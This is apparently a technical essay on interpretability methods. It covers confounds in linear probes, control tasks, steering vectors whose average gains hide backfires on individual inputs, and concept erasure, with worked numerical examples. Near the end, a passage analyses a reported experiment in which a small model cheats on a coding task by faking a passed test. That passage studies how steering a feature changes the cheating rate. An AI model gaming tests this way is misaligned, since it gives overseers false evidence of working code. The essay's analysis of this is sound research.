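The usual probe is right on only about 3% of prompts in the two crossed rows, a reversal like the one lie detectors showed on anti-correlated datasets. When all four rows count equally, its accuracy is about 51%, which looks like chance. The probe reads format accurately in every row, but its score depends on which rows the researcher includes. Sahoo and colleagues' final control removed the signal the probe was reading, so accuracy could only fall to chance. To see a reversal, they would have needed questions of one type written in another benchmark's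 style. With three types, the researcher should also check which wrong answer the probe gives, because a probe that reads benchmark style would label every deductive question written in αNLI's style as abductive.

Training on all four kinds of prompt seems to repair the probe. However, Devbunova tested this version on a random 80/20 split, and the test prompts still come from different datasets than the user requests. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to mark it as a test, so a detection rate of 100% suggests the probe may have learned to recognise that particular dialogue benchmark. Testing the probe on opening lines from a second dialogue benchmark would help show whether it had.

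### Random labels and raw embeddings

An older check estimates how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always be a preposition. The same words recur in the test text, so a probe can do well by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

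A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy reveals less about ELMo, because it could learn random tags almost as well. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so memorising is the best possible strategy.

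A confounded probe can have high selectivity. If each of the 750 reasoning questions had its own random label, a probe would score about 33% on new questions, and the original probe's selectivity would be 67 points. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which would be the wrong conclusion here. Random labels expose a shortcut only if the researcher assigns them according to that shortcut. If all questions from the same benchmark shared one random label, the control probe would also score 100% and selectivity would be zero.

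*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict success from a model's state partway through its reasoning. Such a probe might detect only how far along the state is, so the paper uses two controls. One gives all states at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes beat the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.284 AUROC, so they were detecting more than position.

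A different baseline is a probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before any layer has processed them. If this probe does as well as one on a later layer, the label may be readable from the words alone. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports both kinds of check for probes that identify one of ten emotions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
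| Probe on input embeddings | 54.5% |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe gains 53 points over shuffled labels but only 9 over the embeddings. Braun (2026) therefore argues in *Excess Separability* that a probe separating two sets of texts needs both a random-label control and the strongest possible classifier built from the surface text.

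Every prompt in the reasoning study ended with the same words, so the embedding at the last token was identical for all 750 questions and no probe could have beaten chance there. The low early-layer accuracy therefore doesn't provide such a baseline. Averaging the embeddings of all the question's tokens would have been a fair test, and I expect it would have separated science questions from logic passages easily.

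Comparing two accuracies can also underrate a layer. A deep layer may have lost some information about which word it is processing while gaining information from the context, and the loss can hide the gain. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) therefore measured what a layer adds to a probe that already has the embeddings, and found part of speech accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

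Some probes do pass tests for reliance on surface text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict which capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests written with misleading surface cues, the probes beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the kind of capability.

### Predicting the activation from its features

All these probes predict a label from an activation. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, do the reverse with an encoding probe. They use ridge regression to predict the activation from several features at once, then remove one feature, refit and measure how much the unexplained variance increases. Unexplained variance is the squared prediction error divided by the total variation in the activations. Comparing errors avoids interpreting individual coefficients, whose signs can change when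 features are correlated.

Their motivating example is a probe that identifies a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Most words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe might be recognising words. Here is an invented version with six tokens and two networks, each with a single activation:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| "cat", noun (twice) | 4 | 4 |
| "walk", noun | 2 | 3 |
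| "walk", verb | 2 | 1 |
| "eat", verb (twice) | 0 | 0 |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe for category | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Extra unexplained variance without category | 0 | 0.11 |
| Extra unexplained variance without word identity | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Network A gives "walk" the same activation whether it is a noun or a verb, so it encodes only the word. An ordinary probe still gets the category right five times out of six, but the encoding probe shows that category adds nothing once the word is known. In network B, predicting the activation from the word alone gives 2 for both uses of "walk", while the actual activations are 3 and 1. The squared errors sum to 2, which is 0.11 of the total variation of 18.

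The result depends on "walk" belonging to more than one category. If every word belonged to only one, word identity would determine category, and removing category could not worsen the prediction. Likewise, in a dataset with one benchmark per reasoning type, the encoding probe would give reasoning type a contribution of zero, for the same reason that the residual control ended at chance.

Shen and colleagues compared syntactic with lexical features in the text model BERT and two versions of the speech model wav2vec2. Removing either set of features worsened the prediction in all three models, and removing the lexical features worsened it more. They conclude that the models encode syntax beyond what word information explains.

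That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate grammatical category, because the syntactic set also contains a word's position and the sentence's length. The lexical set represents word identity with 100-dimensional vectors, and a linear classifier recovered part of speech from them only 62.8% of the time. Category may therefore have helped partly by supplying information about the word that the vectors lacked. The ranking is also uncertain, because cutting the vectors to 25 dimensions reduced their contribution in the base speech model to about 57% of its original size.

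In the base speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But removing speaker identity worsened the encoding probe's prediction of the activations less than removing speech-sound features did, so a feature can be easy to decode even if it accounts for little of the activation.

### When form is part of the reasoning

Controls can also remove too much, because some formal differences, unlike whether a question comes from LogiQA, are part of what the labels mean. For example, "All swans are white; these birds are swans; so these birds are white" is deductive. Swapping the last two statements makes the argument abductive, because being swans would now explain why the birds are white. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such patterns to build 216 abductive and 216 deductive problems from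 the same kinds of terms, which matches their vocabulary but lets the arrangement of statements differ. Controlling for the arrangement as well would remove the distinction between abduction and deduction.

Another reason to doubt response length as a control is that Sahoo and colleagues recorded the activation before the model wrote anything, so length is a consequence of what the model did next. If deductive answers are longer because they take more steps, subtracting the effect of length also removes part of the signal from reasoning, like controlling for a mediator.

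Another approach is to vary the reasoning while keeping the questions the same. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) told models to use deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning on questions from four datasets, including questions that the instruction did not suit. Every dataset appeared with every instruction, so the dataset did not indicate which type of reasoning the model had been told to use. Probes could still identify the instructed type from middle and late layers.

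However, the instructions contained the words "deductive", "inductive" and "abductive", and a probe may have detected only which word was in the prompt. In 43.5% of cases, the models used the type of reasoning that suited the question instead of the type requested. Probes decoded the instruction more easily than they decoded whether the response followed it. To detect how the model reasons, a probe would have to distinguish responses that followed the instruction from responses that did not, with the question and instruction held fixed.

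## Steering vectors that help on average and backfire on many inputs

A probe only observes a network, so anything that varies with the probe's label can confound its results. In steering, the researcher chooses when to change the activations, so comparing the same prompts with and without steering removes confounding from the average effect. But the average effect can be positive even if steering has the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs.

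### From pairs of answers to a slope

Contrastive activation addition is a common way to make a steering vector. Each training example is a question with two options, labelled A and B, and only one option shows the target behaviour. The researcher appends each letter to the question in turn, records the activation at that letter, and subtracts one from the other. The steering vector is the average difference over *N* questions:

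*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻)

Here *a*⁺ is the activation for the option that shows the behaviour and *a*⁻ is the activation for the other option. The two prompts differ by one letter.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) multiplied the steering vector *v* by a strength *λ* and added the result to the model's activations, using seven values of *λ* from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured the model's preference for the target answer as the logit of that answer's letter minus the logit of the other letter, where a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. They defined steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to this preference against *λ*. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength raises the preference by 2 logits, and a negative slope means that steering backfires.

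Every input is tested at the same strengths, so the steerability of a dataset is exactly the mean of the steerabilities of its inputs.

### What an average of +0.4 can hide

Suppose 70% of inputs have a steerability of +1 and 30% have −1. The mean is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, the same as if every input had +0.4. With 500 test inputs, the standard error is about 0.04, so the mean is nearly ten standard errors above zero. Testing more inputs would make the estimate of the mean more precise, but steering would still backfire on 30% of them.

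The intervention shows that adding the vector raises the average preference on inputs like these. To attribute this to the concept rather than to any push of that size, a researcher must also compare the vector with random directions. Adding the vector may not raise the preference on a given input, but a researcher can check this by running the network on the same prompt with and without the vector.

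*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. In the example, the variance is 0.84, whereas it would be zero if every input moved by +0.4. But a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.84 could also come from 16% of inputs moving by +2.5 and the rest not moving, in which case no input moves the wrong way. Researchers should therefore also report the share of inputs that moved the wrong way.

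Reversing the vector would not help here, because it would then backfire on the other 70%. Reversing a vector helps when its average effect has the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports this for some vectors that detect a concept well.

### Easier to steer towards B than A

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat using 40 datasets. Most questions concerned a model's personality, opinions or attitudes to risks from AI. In several datasets, steering moved almost half the inputs the wrong way. Where the typical effect was small, the inputs often fell into two clusters, and in some datasets steering had the reverse of its intended effect on one cluster.

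Part of the explanation was the letter assigned to the target answer. Some datasets were easier to steer when the target was A, and others when it was B. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, the target word also mattered, and "Yes" tended to be easier. These differences appeared even though the training data contained every arrangement equally often.

Let *s* be the average steerability on a test set balanced between targets A and B, and let *k* be half the difference between the averages for A and B. Average steerability is then *s + k* when the target is A and *s − k* when it is B. If *s* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.5, these averages are +0.7 and −0.3. The overall average is +0.2, even though steering backfires on average when the target is B. This difference could split the inputs into two clusters of roughly equal size.

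Balancing the training data removes the average difference between A and B activations from the vector, but the remaining vector may still affect the two letters unequally on a new prompt. Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for a letter does not fix this, because it adjusts the output before steering, not how much the output changes as steering strength increases.

The letter changes the size and sign of steering's effect, which statisticians call effect modification. It is not a confounder, because the researcher assigns it at random and it doesn't affect whether steering is applied. The remedy is to report a separate slope for each letter.

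Letter and wording explained much of the variance between inputs in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. According to the informal post, testing many other factors until one explains the variance starts to look like p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to make steering more reliable by changing the training prompts. They built vectors from seven prompt types, some with instructions or worked examples, for 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Every type had a positive average effect, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. No type was clearly best, even though vectors built from different types for the same behaviour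 had cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

### The answer the model already prefers

A model's initial preference may also determine the direction of a steering vector's effect. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector by averaging the activation differences between correct and wrong answers, then added it to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. Adding the vector shifted the model towards whichever answer it already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

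Yu and colleagues propose that such directions represent how probable an answer is under the model, and that adding them amplifies the model's existing preferences. A probing experiment supports the first claim. They trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model gave a higher probability. On a science benchmark, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing the answer text with the highest average log probability.

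If the account is right, steering towards correct answers fails on the questions where a developer needs it. But the steering experiment covered one model and two datasets, and the researchers did not assign the initial preferences. Questions that the model gets wrong may also differ from the others in difficulty or subject, and such a difference could reverse the effect. A better test would be to change the model's preference on the same question, perhaps with a misleading hint.

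Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged a behaviour. Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompt settings when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and transfer success was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This fits the idea that the model's initial preference matters, but it concerns the size of average effects and does not show the effect changing sign on individual inputs.

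### Training examples that point in different directions

Braun and colleagues found that vectors worked better when the individual differences *a*⁺ − *a*⁻ pointed in similar directions. They measured this by directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. Vectors also worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the steering direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis on the same experiments, proposes the explanation that a single straight direction approximates some behaviours poorly. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrast prompts can also differ in length, syntax or answer format. The vector may then encode those differences.

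There is a more mundane reason why agreement should predict steerability. Suppose every difference has length *L* and the directional agreement is *c*. Then

|*v*|² = average of (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻)·*v* = *L*|*v*|*c*

so |*v*| = *Lc*. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5. Their average is (3, 0), which has length 3, and the agreement is 0.6. Two differences of (5, 0) have an agreement of 1 and give a vector of length 5. At the same strength *λ*, the second vector pushes the activations two thirds further in the same direction, so its slope is steeper. A developer could get the same result from the first vector by increasing *λ*.

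Yu and colleagues found something similar when they compared vectors built from questions on which the model had strong preferences with vectors built from questions on which its preferences were weak. The strong-preference vectors steered the model more, but much of the difference disappeared when all the vectors were scaled to the same length.

Length cannot be the whole explanation, because higher agreement also predicted fewer backfires in the experiments by Braun and colleagues, and lengthening a vector does not turn a negative slope into a positive one. The share of inputs that move the wrong way is therefore better evidence about a direction's quality than the average slope.

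### Choosing a layer and choosing a behaviour

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several geometric predictors on 38 datasets and six models. The datasets covered personas (26), safety (7) and truthfulness (5). Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |*v*|² / (variance of *a*⁺ + variance of *a*⁻)

Each variance is summed over all coordinates, so the ratio is high when the two sets of activations are far apart and each is tightly clustered. Another candidate was the intrinsic dimension of the differences, roughly the number of independent ways they vary.

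Each observation was one dataset at one layer of one model. To control for differences between datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each dataset's average from both the predictor and steerability, then correlated what was left. They did the same for layers in a separate analysis. The table shows the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the values.

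| Predictor | Dataset fixed, Pearson | Dataset fixed, rank | Layer fixed, Pearson | Layer fixed, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Directional agreement | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.07 | −0.05 |

A developer choosing where to steer needs to compare layers for the same behaviour, which requires holding the dataset fixed. Holding the layer fixed instead compares behaviours at the same depth, which helps to predict whether a new behaviour will be steerable.

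The signal-to-noise ratio does well in both analyses, although its rank correlation of 0.56 suggests that it orders the layers less reliably than the 0.74 implies. Intrinsic dimension carries some information about layers and almost none about behaviours. Neither analysis holds both dataset and layer fixed, so differences in whichever one varied could account for some of the 0.74 in each.

The correlation between intrinsic dimension and steerability also changes sign between types of dataset. Across the six models, the Pearson correlation was between −0.07 and −0.29 for personas, but between +0.40 and +0.62 for safety and between +0.19 and +0.55 for truthfulness. A correlation pooled across types is therefore a poor guide. These figures also pool layers and datasets within each type, so they don't show whether the sign would still differ at a fixed layer.

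To find out why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known direction plus other features acting as noise. Across 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction. Within groups of runs that shared a noise structure, the median correlation was 0.92. Intrinsic dimension had a pooled correlation of −0.42 with the same measure of match, but the median within groups was 0.006, so the association came from differences between the groups.

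The signal-to-noise ratio also has |*v*|² in its numerator, so it raises the same concern about length as directional agreement does. On the persona datasets, the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone, with one exception among the six models, which is some evidence that it measures more than the vector's length. But the experiments intervened on the models by steering them, not on the ratio itself, and Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that an unknown third variable could influence both the ratio and steerability.

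### Why 0.777 and 0.507 are not comparable

Depth may confound the relationship between how easily an answer can be read from a network's activations and how easily it can be changed. Activations near the end of the network are closer to the output, so both may be easier there.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested a predictor of steering success in Gemma-2-2B. The predictor was how often the logit lens ranked the correct next word first at each layer. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. Billa then measured how much steering raised the probability of a chosen answer, such as "9" in arithmetic problems. Five kinds of task at 26 layers gave 130 observations.

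The pooled rank correlation between the two was 0.777, and the Pearson partial correlation controlling for layer number was 0.507. These figures don't show how much of the 0.27 difference is due to depth, because they also use different types of correlation. The type alone can change the result. If *x* is 1, 2, 3, 4 and *y* is 1, 2, 3, 100, the rank correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.79, without any control. To isolate the effect of controlling for layer number, Billa would have to report either a Pearson correlation without the control or a rank correlation with it.

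The individual tasks show that the gap does not measure confounding. Including layer number raises the figure from 0.814 to 0.869 for sequences such as days of the week, but lowers it from 0.758 to 0.372 for geography, where it is no longer statistically significant.

Controlling for layer number is also weaker than holding the layer fixed, because it removes only a straight-line trend. Suppose both quantities are 0 at layers 1 to 3 and 1 at layer 4. Depth determines both, yet subtracting the best straight line from each leaves identical remainders, so the partial correlation is 1. Billa's accuracies had a similar shape, staying at zero through layer 15 and rising sharply between layers 18 and 24, so the 0.507 may still partly reflect depth. Subtracting each layer's average, as Bhattarai and Alhanai did, would remove any shared depth pattern.

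Billa also shuffled the steering effects among the layers of each task 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.777. But shuffling also destroys the depth trend, so this test cannot rule out depth as the explanation for the correlation.

A developer who only wants a good layer may not care why the predictor works. Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy gave at least 99.7% of the best possible effect in four of the five tasks. But in three of those four, the chosen layer was layer 24, so always steering at layer 24 would have worked equally well for those three.

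The logit lens was more useful for predicting which concepts are steerable. Across tasks that differed in prompt format and number of possible answers, the rank correlation between readability and steerability was only 0.18. Billa then built 25 families of prompts with two answers each, similar group sizes and consistent templates. Across 24 of them, the correlation rose to between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. When concepts that were neither readable nor steerable were excluded, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but at least 0.84 in the larger ones.

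### When a better score is not better steering

Some evaluations combine two effects in one score. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions whose correct answer is "unknown" because they give too little information. Its bias score for these questions multiplies the model's leaning towards stereotypes by how often it names a person at all. Suppose a model names someone on 50 of 100 questions, choosing the stereotyped person 30 times and the other person 20 times. Its leaning is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2 and its score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If steering reduces these counts to 6 and 4, the score falls to 0.02, although the leaning is still 0.2.

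*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) identifies this problem in evaluations of steering. A model that declines to guess does better on these questions, but this is not evidence that the vector reduced its tendency to stereotype.

Steerability also compares steering only with no intervention, so steering could have a positive slope and still work less well than prompting. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports average scores for Llama 3.1 8B on both methods. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1.

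In free text, the effect of steering may not be linear in its strength. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.42 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. The success rate rose with steering strength and then fell, because strong steering made the responses incoherent. Averaged over all tested strengths, success ranged from 11% to 23% depending on the model and method. It was lowest for surface features such as emojis or capital letters. The best strength varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

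Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from the first few generated tokens whether each attempt would be too weak, successful or too strong. The classifier compared the model's activations on those tokens with and without steering. Its average F1 over the three outcomes was about 0.8 for concepts it had trained on and 0.7 for new ones. Predictions for individual attempts are closer to what a developer needs than a prediction for a whole dataset. But "too weak" covers every coherent response that lacks the concept, so the classifier cannot distinguish a vector that had no effect from one that pushed the model the wrong way.

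## Directions that can be read, added or removed with different results

A direction in a network's activations can reveal a property without controlling it, or the reverse. Researchers often find a direction with a probe and then steer with it by adding it to the activations, as if it must do both. Removing the direction can lead to a different conclusion from either probing or steering.

### Three tests of one direction

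If a linear probe can read a property along a direction, the activations contain information about that property.

Steering tests whether adding the direction to the model's activations is sufficient to produce a behaviour. If the behaviour appears, the addition is sufficient on those prompts at that strength, but a similar change in activations may never occur without steering.

Removal tests necessity. The researcher rescales the direction to length 1, calls it *u*, and subtracts the activation's component along it:

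*a′ = a − (a·u)u*

Removing a direction from a model's activations is called projecting it out, or concept erasure when the aim is to delete a property. If the model still shows the behaviour after the property is gone, it did not need the property at that layer.

A two-number activation shows how the tests can disagree. Let *c* be the property and *n* an unrelated variable, each +1 or −1 at random, and let *a* = (*c + n*, *n*). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels *n* and leaves *c*. The probe's direction is (1, −1), although the second number alone carries no information about *c*. The difference between the average activations for the two values of *c* instead points along (1, 0).

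| Direction | AUROC when reading with it | AUROC of a new probe after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The probe's direction reads the property better, but removing the mean difference erases the property. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the mean difference a pattern. A pattern is how the activations move when the property changes, whereas a filter also depends on what the probe has to cancel.

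Now suppose a later layer uses only the second number. Adding (1, −1) changes the output, even though *c* never affects that number in normal use. So steering with a direction can work even when the model doesn't use the property associated with that direction.

### Removal that leaves the information behind

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks on tasks such as tracking bracket depth or whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far. Jiang projected out a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. In every network tested, the new probe recovered the original accuracy (0.987 before and 0.988 after, in one case). Because the projection had not removed the information, the size of any drop in task performance could not show whether the network needed it.

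Jiang's remedy is to fit a linear probe, remove the direction it finds, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or 100 directions have been removed. Jiang then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and another that tracks permutations, removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing random sets eliminated at most 3.9%.

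But those large drops were almost guaranteed, because nearly all of them came from the last of four layers and the erased variable was the answer the network had to give. If no linear probe can find the answer there, a linear output step will perform poorly too. The bracket task is better evidence. Removing 32 directions from a transformer's first layer, which has three more layers after it, caused an 83% drop, compared with 4% for random directions.

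Jiang's objection applies less to mean differences. For a property with two values, projecting out the mean difference makes the two averages equal, so a linear probe can no longer detect the property in the data used to compute the averages. A nonlinear probe might still detect it, and later layers might rebuild it from other tokens.

### A failure that probes detect and steering does not fix

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) applied all three tests to Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. Liu studied "overthinking", defined as a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts.

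A probe separated overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. This figure appears in the abstract as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, but the balanced accuracy in the detailed results is 62.3%. The signal is real but weak, since the probe caught only 34% of the overthinking cases and always guessing "other" would have given 66.7% overall accuracy.

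Liu then tried 29 steering configurations, and none reliably improved accuracy on the test questions. The main method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. The three interventions that Liu examined in detail still changed 38% to 56% of answers.

The null result across 29 tests is weaker evidence than it may appear, because each test had only about 20% power. Liu calculates that a true gain of 2.5 points would almost never produce so many results near zero, but the calculation seems to treat the tests as independent, even though they share questions and use related vectors.

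The headline probe also distinguishes one kind of error from another, but correcting an error means moving from a wrong answer to a right one. A probe for wrong versus right answers reached 81.5%, and steering based on it gained 1.5 points (*p* = 0.30). Finally, Liu collected the errors with more random sampling than the main steering tests used. With less randomness, the model usually answers the overthinking questions correctly, which leaves few such errors to fix. Liu repeated one method on 300 questions at the sampling setting used to collect the errors, and accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

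Projecting out the mean difference between correct and overthinking answers did lower accuracy, by 3.6 points (*p* = 0.01), fixing 131 answers and breaking 177. (The abstract calls this method LEACE, a more careful form of erasure, but according to a footnote, Liu did not test the full version.) On a 300-question subset, erasure lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while erasing ten random directions gave an average change of +0.3 and a worst result of −2.0.

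Liu favors entanglement as the explanation, meaning that the overthinking signal shares directions with the computation that produces correct answers. Only about 12% of the overthinking vector's squared length is specific to overthinking, and the rest lies along a direction common to all the error types. For a refusal vector, which did steer the model, the specific share is 99.9%. Adding the common direction on every question cut accuracy by 12.1 points.

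Alternatively, the direction may be a necessary part of correct reasoning and not an error signal. Liu accepts that the erasure result fits this explanation equally well. Projecting out only the specific 12% might help decide between the two. If a separable error signal exists, this narrower projection should reduce overthinking without the wider damage.

A small nonlinear network trained on the same labels gained 2.8 points (*p* = 0.025). This is modest evidence that an intervention can use the information if it adapts to each activation.

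### A readable variable that did not control bets

People tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one, a pattern economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for it in Gemma 3 4B, using the direction given by the mean difference between prompts with settled and open outcomes. On new pairs of prompts, the settled version scored higher along this direction 91% of the time, and 81% of the time when the prompts also asked for a bet.

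The score did not significantly predict the model's bets after controls for subject, gain or loss, amount and other features of the prompt. Without those controls, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score went with a bet 84 Swiss francs higher, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. With them, the difference fell to 5 francs.

One of those controls, "pair role", appears to record whether the outcome was open or settled, which is also what the direction measures. If so, the 5-franc figure shows only that a stronger reading does not predict a larger bet among prompts of the same status, and status itself could still affect the bet.

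Steering is the better test. Positive strengths push towards "settled" and negative ones towards "open".

| Steering strength | Average change in wager, francs | Average change in risk rating, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

Wagers rose slightly whichever way the vector pointed, whereas reversing a vector that controlled wagers should reverse its effect. The median change was zero throughout, but the vector could still have had opposite effects on different prompts.

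The risk ratings, by contrast, fall steadily as the steering strength rises, which is the direction expected from the human effect after losses. Walsh and Barkett count this as a null result too, and the total change is less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. But they report no confidence intervals or random-direction runs, so we cannot tell from the table whether the change is a very weak effect or noise. About a quarter of the prompts also dropped out for lack of valid answers, and steering may have affected which ones.

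### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf found the reverse pattern in the function-vector study, which tested 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models. A combination counted as steerable if steering with the vectors gave an average accuracy above 10%. It counted as decodable if, at some layer of the unsteered model, the logit lens ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 10% of the time. Ten combinations were only steerable, three were only decodable, 58 were both, and one was neither.

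Nadaf then trained a nonlinear probe, with a control probe that learned shuffled answers. The real probe had to beat the control by five percentage points as well as pass the 10% threshold. It recovered the answer in five of the ten cases:

- capital cities in base Llama and instruct Mistral
- categories in base Llama
- first letters in instruct Llama and instruct Gemma

The clearest was first letters in Gemma, where the logit lens found 8% of answers, the nonlinear probe 91% and its control 35%.

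Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder. Three of them come from the object-colour task, in base Llama, instruct Gemma and instruct Mistral. The control probes scored 88% to 99% there, because ten guesses cover most of the common colours. No real probe could have beaten these controls by much, so the three cases are untested. That leaves first letters in base Llama and synonyms in instruct Mistral.

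A vector can steer a model toward an answer even if the answer can't be read from the vector. For example, a vector that makes the model name a capital doesn't need to contain "Paris", because later layers can retrieve it. Nadaf likewise concludes that function vectors carry instructions, partly because they work best when added at early layers.

Differences in scoring may also explain some of the gap. A steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the next token. For capitals in base Llama, the lens gave the right answer only 5.6% of the time even at the last layer, where its output is the model's next-token prediction. That would happen if the model started a new line before answering.

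### When removal and injection do the same thing

Removing a feature can raise a behaviour even if the feature does not normally suppress it. A LessWrong post, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, describes an experiment in which this happens. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under its rule against AI-written text, and the results come from one small model, Gemma-2-2B, so the numbers need replication, but the logical point does not depend on them.

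In the post's experiment, the model had one attempt left to fix code and could cheat by faking a passed test. One feature from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, predicted cheating. Setting that feature to zero raised the cheating rate by about 25 percentage points, and so did forcing it high.

Taken alone, the first experiment would suggest that the feature prevents cheating, and the second that it causes cheating. The post suggests that both interventions disrupted the model's deliberation. Any large change from a feature's usual value could do that, and setting it to zero may be a large change. Similarly, accuracy fell both when Liu added the shared direction and when Liu removed the closely aligned overthinking direction.

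*BiasFlow* (2026) gives another reason to interpret the sign of a removal effect cautiously. The removed direction may contain information about the correct answer as well as the attribute it is named after, so a drop in accuracy does not show which the network was using.

The post also shows how validation on pooled data can mislead. It describes probes trained to predict cheating from the activation at the end of the prompt, across 17 combinations of scenario and steering. Their AUROCs were 0.80 to 0.90 under ordinary cross-validation, but fell to between 0.49 and 0.52 when each whole condition was held out in turn.

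Cheating rates differed greatly between conditions. In one condition none of 50 runs cheated, and in another 28 of 50 did. A probe that could only distinguish these two conditions would score 0.85 on the pooled runs, even though it could not predict which runs within a condition would cheat.

The probe result can't support the post's inference that the model doesn't commit to cheating until it is writing its answer. If all the runs in a condition shared one prompt and one steering setting, as the description suggests, their activations at the end of the prompt were identical. Random sampling then determined which runs cheated, so no probe on those activations could have beaten chance within a condition.

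### What random directions can rule out

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested contrastive activation addition against comparison vectors on four models and seven behaviours. Across 109 settings, the contrastive vectors raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions. Three kinds of comparison vector had average effects near zero.

| Comparison vector | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves |
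|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal size | Any push this large has the effect | Another meaningful direction would do as well |
| Vector from the same examples, with the two answers in each pair swapped at random | The examples and the averaging produce the effect whatever the labels | The answers differ in something besides the behaviour |
| Random direction scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts equally | General disruption produces the effect | Another meaningful direction would do as well |

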